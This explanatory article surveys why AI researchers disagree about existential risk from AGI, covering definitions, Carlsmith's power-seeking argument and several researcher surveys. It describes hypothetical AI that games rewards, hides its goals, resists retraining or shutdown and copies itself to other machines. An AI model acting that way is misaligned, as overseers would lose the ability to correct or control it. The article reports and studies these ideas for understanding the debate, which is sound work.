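# Why AGI researchers disagree about whether AGI threatens humanity's existence

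## What do "AGI", "existential risk" and "AGI researcher" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and researchers disagree about whether it could end humanity, even when they have similar training. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun has said this is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out.

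For most of AI's history, the dispute was about a technology far in the future. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI has also settled famous open problems in mathematics. Leading researchers now talk about AGI arriving within years.

### AGI and superintelligence

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace people wherever industry or an army needs someone to think, from running a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud warned of a fully automated war machine that would act on orders "without delay or resistance".

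The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book on human-level AI with Cassio Pennachin around 2002. He thought its provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg later co-founded the company that is now Google DeepMind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which Legg co-wrote there with Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work.

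Published definitions of AGI still differ, so the question of whether AGI is dangerous changes with the definition. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system would act largely by itself and could do most paid jobs.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological test instead. It defines AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", measured by ten equally weighted groups of tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. The paper distinguishes this human-level AI from "economy-level" AI, since a system could pass the test without the specialised know-how that employers pay for. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. That score is more than a year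 old and several generations of models have followed, but it shows how the definition matters, because a system could transform the economy and still fall short of AGI if it couldn't store new long-term memories.

Definitions of AGI also differ in how capable a system must be. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, across ten mental faculties. One possible threshold is outperforming half the sample on every faculty, and a much harder one is reaching the 99th percentile on every faculty. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises an earlier DeepMind scheme that ranges from "competent" AGI, which matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, to "superhuman" AGI, which outperforms everyone.

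The top of that ladder is close to what most writers call superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain. But usage varies, and one definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reserves "AGI" for AI that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. So two researchers can agree about every fact and still disagree about whether AGI threatens humanity's existence, because one is thinking of AI that does office work without tiring and the other of AI far beyond any human mind.

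Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined the dangerous kind of system by three different properties in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021): it outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion; it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives; and its picture of the world is accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people. A system could have all these properties and still fail the hearing tests in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. A system that acts only when someone types a question could pass all the tests in that scheme.

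### Existential risk and p(doom)

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade would be horrible, but Bostrom classed both as endurable rather than existential because humanity could eventually recover.

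Extinction is the simplest existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research centre at Oxford, observed that everyone understands "extinction risk", whereas "existential risk" is jargon. But "extinction risk" leaves out permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps even in comfort, while AI systems control the future and nobody can take that control back. Disempowerment counts as existential if it drastically reduces what humanity could become. An AI-assisted attack that killed millions would not count if society recovered, and neither would most other harms people fear from AI, such as mass manipulation or new kinds of warfare.

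Bostrom's wording refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", not to the human species, which leaves open whether a world of flourishing AI successors would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith does not assume that humans should always keep power either. In his report, he worries about AI systems disempowering people who have lost control of them.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The phrase began as shorthand among programmers and AI researchers on internet forums and became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. People who quote a figure often don't say which outcome or period it covers, or whether it assumes that someone builds AGI, and these details can change the number a lot. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, estimated a roughly 50% chance that humanity irreversibly messes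 up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but put human extinction at about 20%. Carlsmith's estimate, which was about 5% in 2021 and rose above 10% the following year, covers only catastrophes before 2070 that are caused by misaligned AI seeking power.

### The argument that AGI could be an existential risk

People worry about AGI for many reasons, including its use by terrorists or dictators. The argument at the centre of the dispute concerns AI that nobody means to be harmful. Carlsmith gives it in six premises, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a shorter version. Its core is four claims:

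1. People build AI systems that are highly capable, including at the tasks that confer power.
2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from ours.
3. They seek power as a means to those goals.
4. We cannot correct them, and lose control for good.

The case for expecting such capability starts with the human brain. People dominate the planet largely because they can plan, learn and cooperate better than other animals, and nothing suggests that the brain is the limit. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip can run through billions of cycles, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Companies also have strong reasons to build systems that plan and act, since customers want whole jobs done, not just advice on how to do them. Carlsmith adds that planning could emerge as a by-product of training a system hard enough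 on something else.

The claim about goals brings in alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Carlsmith separates misalignment from ordinary failure with the example of an AI that trades shares. If it tries to make money and loses it through a bad forecast, it is incompetent but not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour is competent pursuit of the wrong thing, more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a poor presentation. (Alignment in this sense does not make a system good. A perfectly aligned system in the hands of a tyrant would serve the tyrant.)

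Training can produce the wrong goal in two ways, and small experiments have shown both. The philosopher David Thorstad collects several of these experiments in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In the first kind of failure, designers reward a stand-in for what they want. One agent, rewarded for having as few visibly unwatered tomatoes as possible, learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. In the second kind, the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. In a new setting full of keys, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

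In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which a system could use to count grains of sand as readily as to cure diseases. On this view, intelligence alone would not make a system see that its goal is foolish. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not which goals real systems will have.

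Most misalignment would not threaten anyone's survival. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. That could do serious harm, but the system does not try to gain or keep power over people. The step from a wrong goal to a dangerous one depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means. An agent is more likely to reach almost any goal if it still exists, so most goals give it a reason to avoid being switched off. It is also more likely to reach its present goal if nobody changes that goal. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources help with nearly any goal. An agent could seek these means without feelings or a will to dominate. Bostrom compares this to filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble, not because they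 have a drive to do it.

Carlsmith points to a rudimentary example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team earned reward for touching the objects, but both learned to take control of them because this helped them win. The hiders, for example, learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them.

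Thorstad, a critic of the argument, separates three claims that are often grouped under the name "instrumental convergence". The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue power. The third and strongest is that they will pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for existential risk depends on the third claim, while the hide-and-seek result illustrates only that resources are useful and that agents in a toy world pursue them.

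When technology fails, engineers normally repair it and learn from the accident. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist repair, because retraining or shutdown would stop it from reaching that goal. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it. The system might hide its goal, or copy itself to other machines so that switching off the original achieves little. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists the opposite property, corrigibility, among the field's open problems. A corrigible system cooperates when people try to fix their mistakes in building it.

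Some versions of the argument add an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself, the improved version finds further improvements, and people have little time to react. Carlsmith puts less weight on this, and his argument does not require a single system to take over the world, because many separate failures could add up to the same loss of control.

Carlsmith's last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, differs from the others because it is partly a question of values. He estimates the overall risk by giving each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplying the probabilities. Moderate disagreements therefore compound. Someone who gives each of the six premises 90% arrives at a 53% chance of catastrophe, while someone who gives each 60% arrives at about 5%.

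### Who counts as an AGI researcher

News reports about what "AI researchers" believe draw on at least four groups. The smallest is the community that took the name AGI in the 2000s. It formed around Goertzel's book and a series of AGI conferences, when much of the field still avoided talk of human-level AI. People joined it because they already thought general intelligence was something people could work on.

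People who publish machine-learning papers are a far larger group, and large academic surveys often recruit from them. Many work on a narrow problem, such as reading medical images or speeding up a training method, and have never set out to build AGI. Staff at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models, are closer to the technology. They may see systems months before outsiders do, and their income depends on those systems selling.

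Safety researchers mainly try to prevent harm from AI rather than make it more capable. They work at nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, government institutes, university centres, specialist laboratories such as Redwood Research, and frontier labs. One person can belong to several of these groups. Legg, for example, suggested the name AGI, helped to found a frontier lab and now co-writes papers on how to measure progress towards AGI.

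Survey results can depend considerably on which researchers are asked. Everitt and colleagues report two surveys about when AGI might arrive. Baum and colleagues questioned 21 people who attended the 2009 AGI conference, and the median date for superhuman AGI was 2045. Grace and colleagues heard from 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and the median date for AI that does every task better than human workers was 2061. The difference between the groups can't be assumed to explain the whole 16-year gap, because the questions and survey years also differed. Within the machine-learning survey, respondents from Asia expected AGI more than 30 years sooner than those from North America. Both surveys predate today's systems and are no guide to current opinion.

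People's views about danger also influence which group they join. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely has a reason to become a safety researcher, and to refuse a job at a frontier lab or resign from one. High estimates among safety researchers may therefore reflect who chose the work as well as what the work taught them. Inventories of AGI projects record the aims that organisations publish rather than their staff's views. A company that says it works for the benefit of humanity may employ engineers whose views range from confidence to dread.

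## How far apart are researchers' views of the danger?

AI researchers differ widely on how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, with some putting the chance at zero and others at 50% or more. In October 2023, the typical respondent to one of the largest surveys of AI researchers put it at 5%, and more than a third said at least 10%. In another of the largest surveys, in the summer of 2024, only about 3% of respondents named existential risk as what most worried them about AI. The two results seem to conflict mostly because the first survey asked how likely such an outcome is, while the second asked which risk worried respondents most.

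### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round. The group tried to reach everyone who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. It wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (15%) took part. The respondents were machine-learning authors in general, not AGI specialists, and only about one in ten said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

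Nearly every respondent answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For one, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

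The other question, which made no such assumption, asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts wrote three versions and assigned them at random. One had no further conditions, one covered only catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI, and one covered only the next 100 years.

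| What the question covered | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

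The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. The mean was 9% for the question with five outcomes and 16.2% for the version without conditions. The second figure is from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question with an audience at Harvard University.

Wording clearly affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could end humanity, so its probability can't be higher than that of an AI catastrophe from any cause. Yet the median for loss of control was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. The median was probably higher because a catastrophe with a named cause is easier to picture. The five-outcome question may have lowered the mean, because respondents also had to assign probability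 to the good outcomes. A gap between 5% and 10% in a survey like this therefore means little. The more reliable finding is that on all four questions most respondents gave at least 5%, and between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%.

About 68% of these people thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. So you can't tell from a researcher's optimism about AI whether they think it could kill everyone.

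The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the year by which respondents saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. So researchers as a group came to expect the technology much sooner without becoming more afraid of it. AI Impacts had expanded its survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else in 2023, so the new venues probably don't explain the change.

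Respondents agreed more about AI safety research. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give it a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. But they disagreed about how fast AI should progress: 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39% said faster progress and 27% preferred the current pace.

AI Impacts does not appear to have published its 2024 survey results. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology that they were "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a paper from November 2026, still used the 2023 answers to compare human researchers with 241 AI models on the extinction question.

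The best-known figures are therefore three years old, and AI has already advanced faster than some of the forecasts collected with them predicted. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. AI has since solved several such problems. Researchers underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but they may or may not have underestimated the danger, since someone can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right that people will stay in control.

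Researchers may also have become more supportive of slowing AI development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In a 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress, but the two surveys' questions covered different things, so the higher figure is weak evidence that opinion has changed.

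### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They wanted to know what researchers would bring up without a list of dangers in front of them.

The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. After removing incomplete surveys and those without consent, it analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government. The sample included social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool, so it was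 broader than the AI Impacts sample.

A total of 3,718 people answered the open question. The researchers read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer. No single worry dominated:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
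| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% as a corrective to AI safety work that concentrates on speculative, long-term risks. But the figure depends on how finely they divided the answers. One person wrote of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable and act more independently. The team classified this as disempowerment, although many definitions of existential risk would include permanent disempowerment. Another person worried about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests. The team put this under alignment and control.

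Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI and disempowerment add up to 10.4%, so about nine in ten respondents named something else. That total is a generous upper limit on the share worried about extinction, since some answers may be counted twice and many worries about alignment have nothing to do with extinction.

Respondents were also positive about AI overall. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% thought its benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked members of the public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. Researchers and the public agreed more about which harms to expect. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list.

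### Those who think AGI is inevitable

About half of the London respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side. The survey did not define AGI.

Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. This makes sense, because someone who doubts that AGI is coming has little reason to fear it and good reason to be annoyed by people who promise it.

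More surprisingly, the people who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The group most worried about existential risk was therefore also the keenest on speed, though the same individuals need not have held both views. Since 95% of those who called AGI inevitable named a worry other than existential risk, most of the support for speed could have come from people who expect AGI and look forward to it. The London results show only that the two groups differ, not that believing AGI inevitable causes either attitude. Those who believed it were also more worried about privacy (5% against 2%), which has no obvious connection with AGI and suggests that the groups differ in other ways too.

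The gaps between other subgroups were mostly small. Women named bias more often than men (8% versus 4%). Researchers in companies named hype more often than those elsewhere (7% versus 4%) and were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

### How both surveys can be right

If ten researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50%, their median estimate would be 5% and their mean 10.8%. Four of the ten estimates would be at least 10%. Removing just the 50% estimate would lower the mean to 6.4% but leave the median at 5%.

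Suppose someone asks the same ten people what worries them most about AI. The two at zero will name something other than extinction. Those at 5% or 10% may name fake videos or fraud, because these are already happening and humanity will, they think, probably survive. Even the researcher at 50% might name the cause of the catastrophe, "companies that only care about winning", and that answer would go into a category about profit. If none of the ten names extinction, a survey of greatest worries would put existential risk at zero, although the group's mean estimate is above 10%.

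The AI Impacts survey provides evidence for this explanation. It also had 1,345 of its respondents rate how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and their answers resembled those of the London sample. The spread of false information came top, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern. In addition, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, even though respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% or more.

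This combination is still odd. A 5% chance of killing more than eight billion people amounts to more than 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who ranked dangers by multiplying probability by harm would put extinction near the top even at 1%. Researchers who say 5% and then name fake news may be more concerned with harms they can see or do something about, or they may not firmly believe their own estimate. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

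In a third large survey, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues questioned 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were simply positive, 9.5% were sceptical, and most of the rest had no clear pattern. Among the public, only 21.2% saw both high risks and high benefits. The study concerned AI's effects on society in general, so scientists who saw high risks do not necessarily believe that AI could cause extinction.

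Popular accounts of these surveys often go further than the results. The London team's own account for general readers, from Responsible AI UK, is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But the survey asked what worried people most, and somebody can be seriously concerned about a danger that isn't their greatest worry. Reporting the AI Impacts figures as a chance of extinction is equally misleading, because the questions also cover permanent disempowerment, and Grace says some respondents wrote in comments that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind.

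### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the 20,000 people invited to take the AI Impacts survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of the questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objects to those that tell respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will be built, an assumption not every AI researcher accepts.

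That objection is fair for the question with five outcomes, which assumes that such machines will exist, but not for the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, which do not. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, believes there is only a 5% chance of disaster from them. News reports that leave out the assumption would double that estimate. On the other three questions, someone who thought AGI impossible could have answered zero, and the medians were no lower.

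Dietterich's broader point, that asking about extinction at all presents it as a serious possibility, is harder to answer. A respondent who had never considered extinction may pick a small number to be polite. Grace notes that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. That makes the survey less lopsided than Dietterich suggests, but it doesn't show how many people would have raised extinction unprompted. The London survey is better evidence on that.

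O'Donovan and colleagues, the London team, object to asking researchers for forecasts at all. They argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves out the views of those who think about risk in other terms. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Grace accepts part of this criticism. In the *FAQ* she writes that researchers' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates. For example, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers as odds. Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. Grace doubts that this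 effect explains her results. She argues that a researcher who really meant one in a million would probably round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%.

She gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Second, governments have to guess about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology or speed it up, so they may as well know what informed people guess. The first reason is stronger, because a median of 5% is good evidence of what researchers will say when asked, even if it is poor evidence of the danger itself.

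The two teams have also argued about response rates. Grace gives 4% for the London survey and 15% for her own AI Impacts survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for London. Both London figures are correct, because 7.6% of those invited started the survey and about 4% were included in the analysis. The 15% for AI Impacts counts everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison. About 14% of those invited by AI Impacts reached the last question, compared with about 5% who completed the London survey. AI Impacts had the higher rate on both measures, probably in part because it offered $50 and the London team offered nothing.

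A low response rate is a problem only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Researchers who fear extinction might be keener to take part in a survey about it, which would raise the AI Impacts figures. To prevent this, AI Impacts told invitees only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate was also 5%. This is her best evidence, because people who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to join a survey to campaign about it.

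But the same result suggests that some respondents may not be very sure of their estimates. If people who can't remember thinking about the question have the same median answer as everyone else, their 5% may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the danger may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it.

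Two surveys by other teams, both cited by Grace and colleagues, suggest that researchers are concerned about catastrophe, but that their level of concern depends on the sample and the question. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning authors, whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

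### Safety leaders, forecasters and lab staff

The gaps are larger between groups that chose, or were chosen for, different kinds of work. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave their estimates before attending a summit on the subject. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included both specialists and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events.

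| Group | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Experts on existential risk in general (15) | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI Impacts respondents (655) | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
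| Safety leaders (59) | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The tournament's question covered only extinction, so its figures should be lower than estimates that also include disempowerment. The AI experts' 3% is therefore roughly in line with the conference authors' 5%, particularly as the tournament had few AI experts and the uncertainty around their median runs from about 0.5% to 10%. Superforecasters were clearly less worried than the AI experts. They may have been better at judging probabilities or worse at judging AI, but this can't be checked yet because the question is about events up to 2100.

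The safety leaders' median risk estimate is five times that of the conference authors, and their mean is 34%. They give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. Some of the difference in risk estimates may come from the timing of the surveys, since AI improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, but much of it probably reflects who goes into safety work.

Self-selection can greatly change a survey's result. Before the Harvard event on existential risk from AI, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40% to 60% band. They had chosen to attend and were not a sample of researchers.

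Estimates within a single group can differ more than the medians of different groups do. In the 2022 tournament, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of superforecasters and specialists gave estimates from less than one in a million to 37%. They were all asked about the same outcome and the same deadline, so differences in wording can't explain that range.

The views of staff at frontier labs are the hardest to measure, because there appears to be no representative survey of them. The AI Impacts sample includes researchers in industry, whose median estimate was at least 5%, but "industry" covers far more than those labs. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty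 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but such a small, hand-picked group can't represent thousands of employees. Some lab researchers have given their own estimates in public. One at Anthropic gave a figure above 10% in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Colleagues who think the danger is negligible have less reason to say so publicly, so public statements probably make lab staff look more worried than they are.

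## Which beliefs separate those who fear AGI from those who do not?

Researchers who fear AGI mostly expect AI systems to pursue their own goals and resist correction, while those who don't fear it mostly expect tools that people can switch off, or faults that engineers can fix as they appear. Nearly everyone on both sides wants humanity to survive, so they disagree largely about what will happen.

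*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of whom work on AI, disagreed about existential risk more over factual questions than over values. The researchers used AI models to break down what guests said between 2018 and 2026 into premises, then compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. Where an optimist and a pessimist contradicted each other, 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes, such as whether good AI systems could contain bad ones, 26% concerned forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. Podcast guests are not a sample of researchers, and they often leave their values unspoken. The AI models tried to fill in unspoken premises but may have missed some.

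### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

The most detailed survey of these beliefs, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), was small. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a response rate of about 10%. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge-based ERA fellowship, which funded the study. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

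Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. The table gives the share of all participants who agreed with each statement and the average rating in each group.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
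| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
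| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. In what Field calls the "controllable tool" view, people who thought AI would remain a tool also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that the risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, people expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These beliefs were also related to how soon people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement that we can always turn AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it built rated it 1.8.

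The group averages suggest that "controllable" matters more than "tool" in Field's label. Academics and people in industry expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation almost as much as safety researchers did. But they were much more confident that people could switch AI off, and much more inclined to call the risks overstated. Many machine-learning researchers may therefore expect AI to develop such drives but also expect people to cope with them.

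Someone can also take the risks seriously and still think others exaggerate them. Among participants, 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43% said the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth said both.

The safety researchers' averages come from very few people, most of them from one fellowship. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten of 111 people. But probably only seven of them rated the statements, because each of their nine averages matches a whole number divided by seven (1.29, for example, is 9/7 rounded).

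### Familiarity with safety research

Field also asked how well participants knew eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety. Nearly half (47%) knew the alignment problem fairly well or well, compared with 23% for scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves). The share was 21% for instrumental convergence and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

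Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. A table in the same paper shows that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

Participants who knew AI safety terms worried more. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Other links were weaker. For example, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers.

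Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its premises. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and the fellows of a safety programme are likely to be both worried and well read. Either could produce the correlation between knowing the literature and worrying about AI, even if reading changed nobody's mind. Field also found that safety researchers knew somewhat less about standard machine-learning ideas, so a sceptic could equally argue that people fear AI because they don't know how it works.

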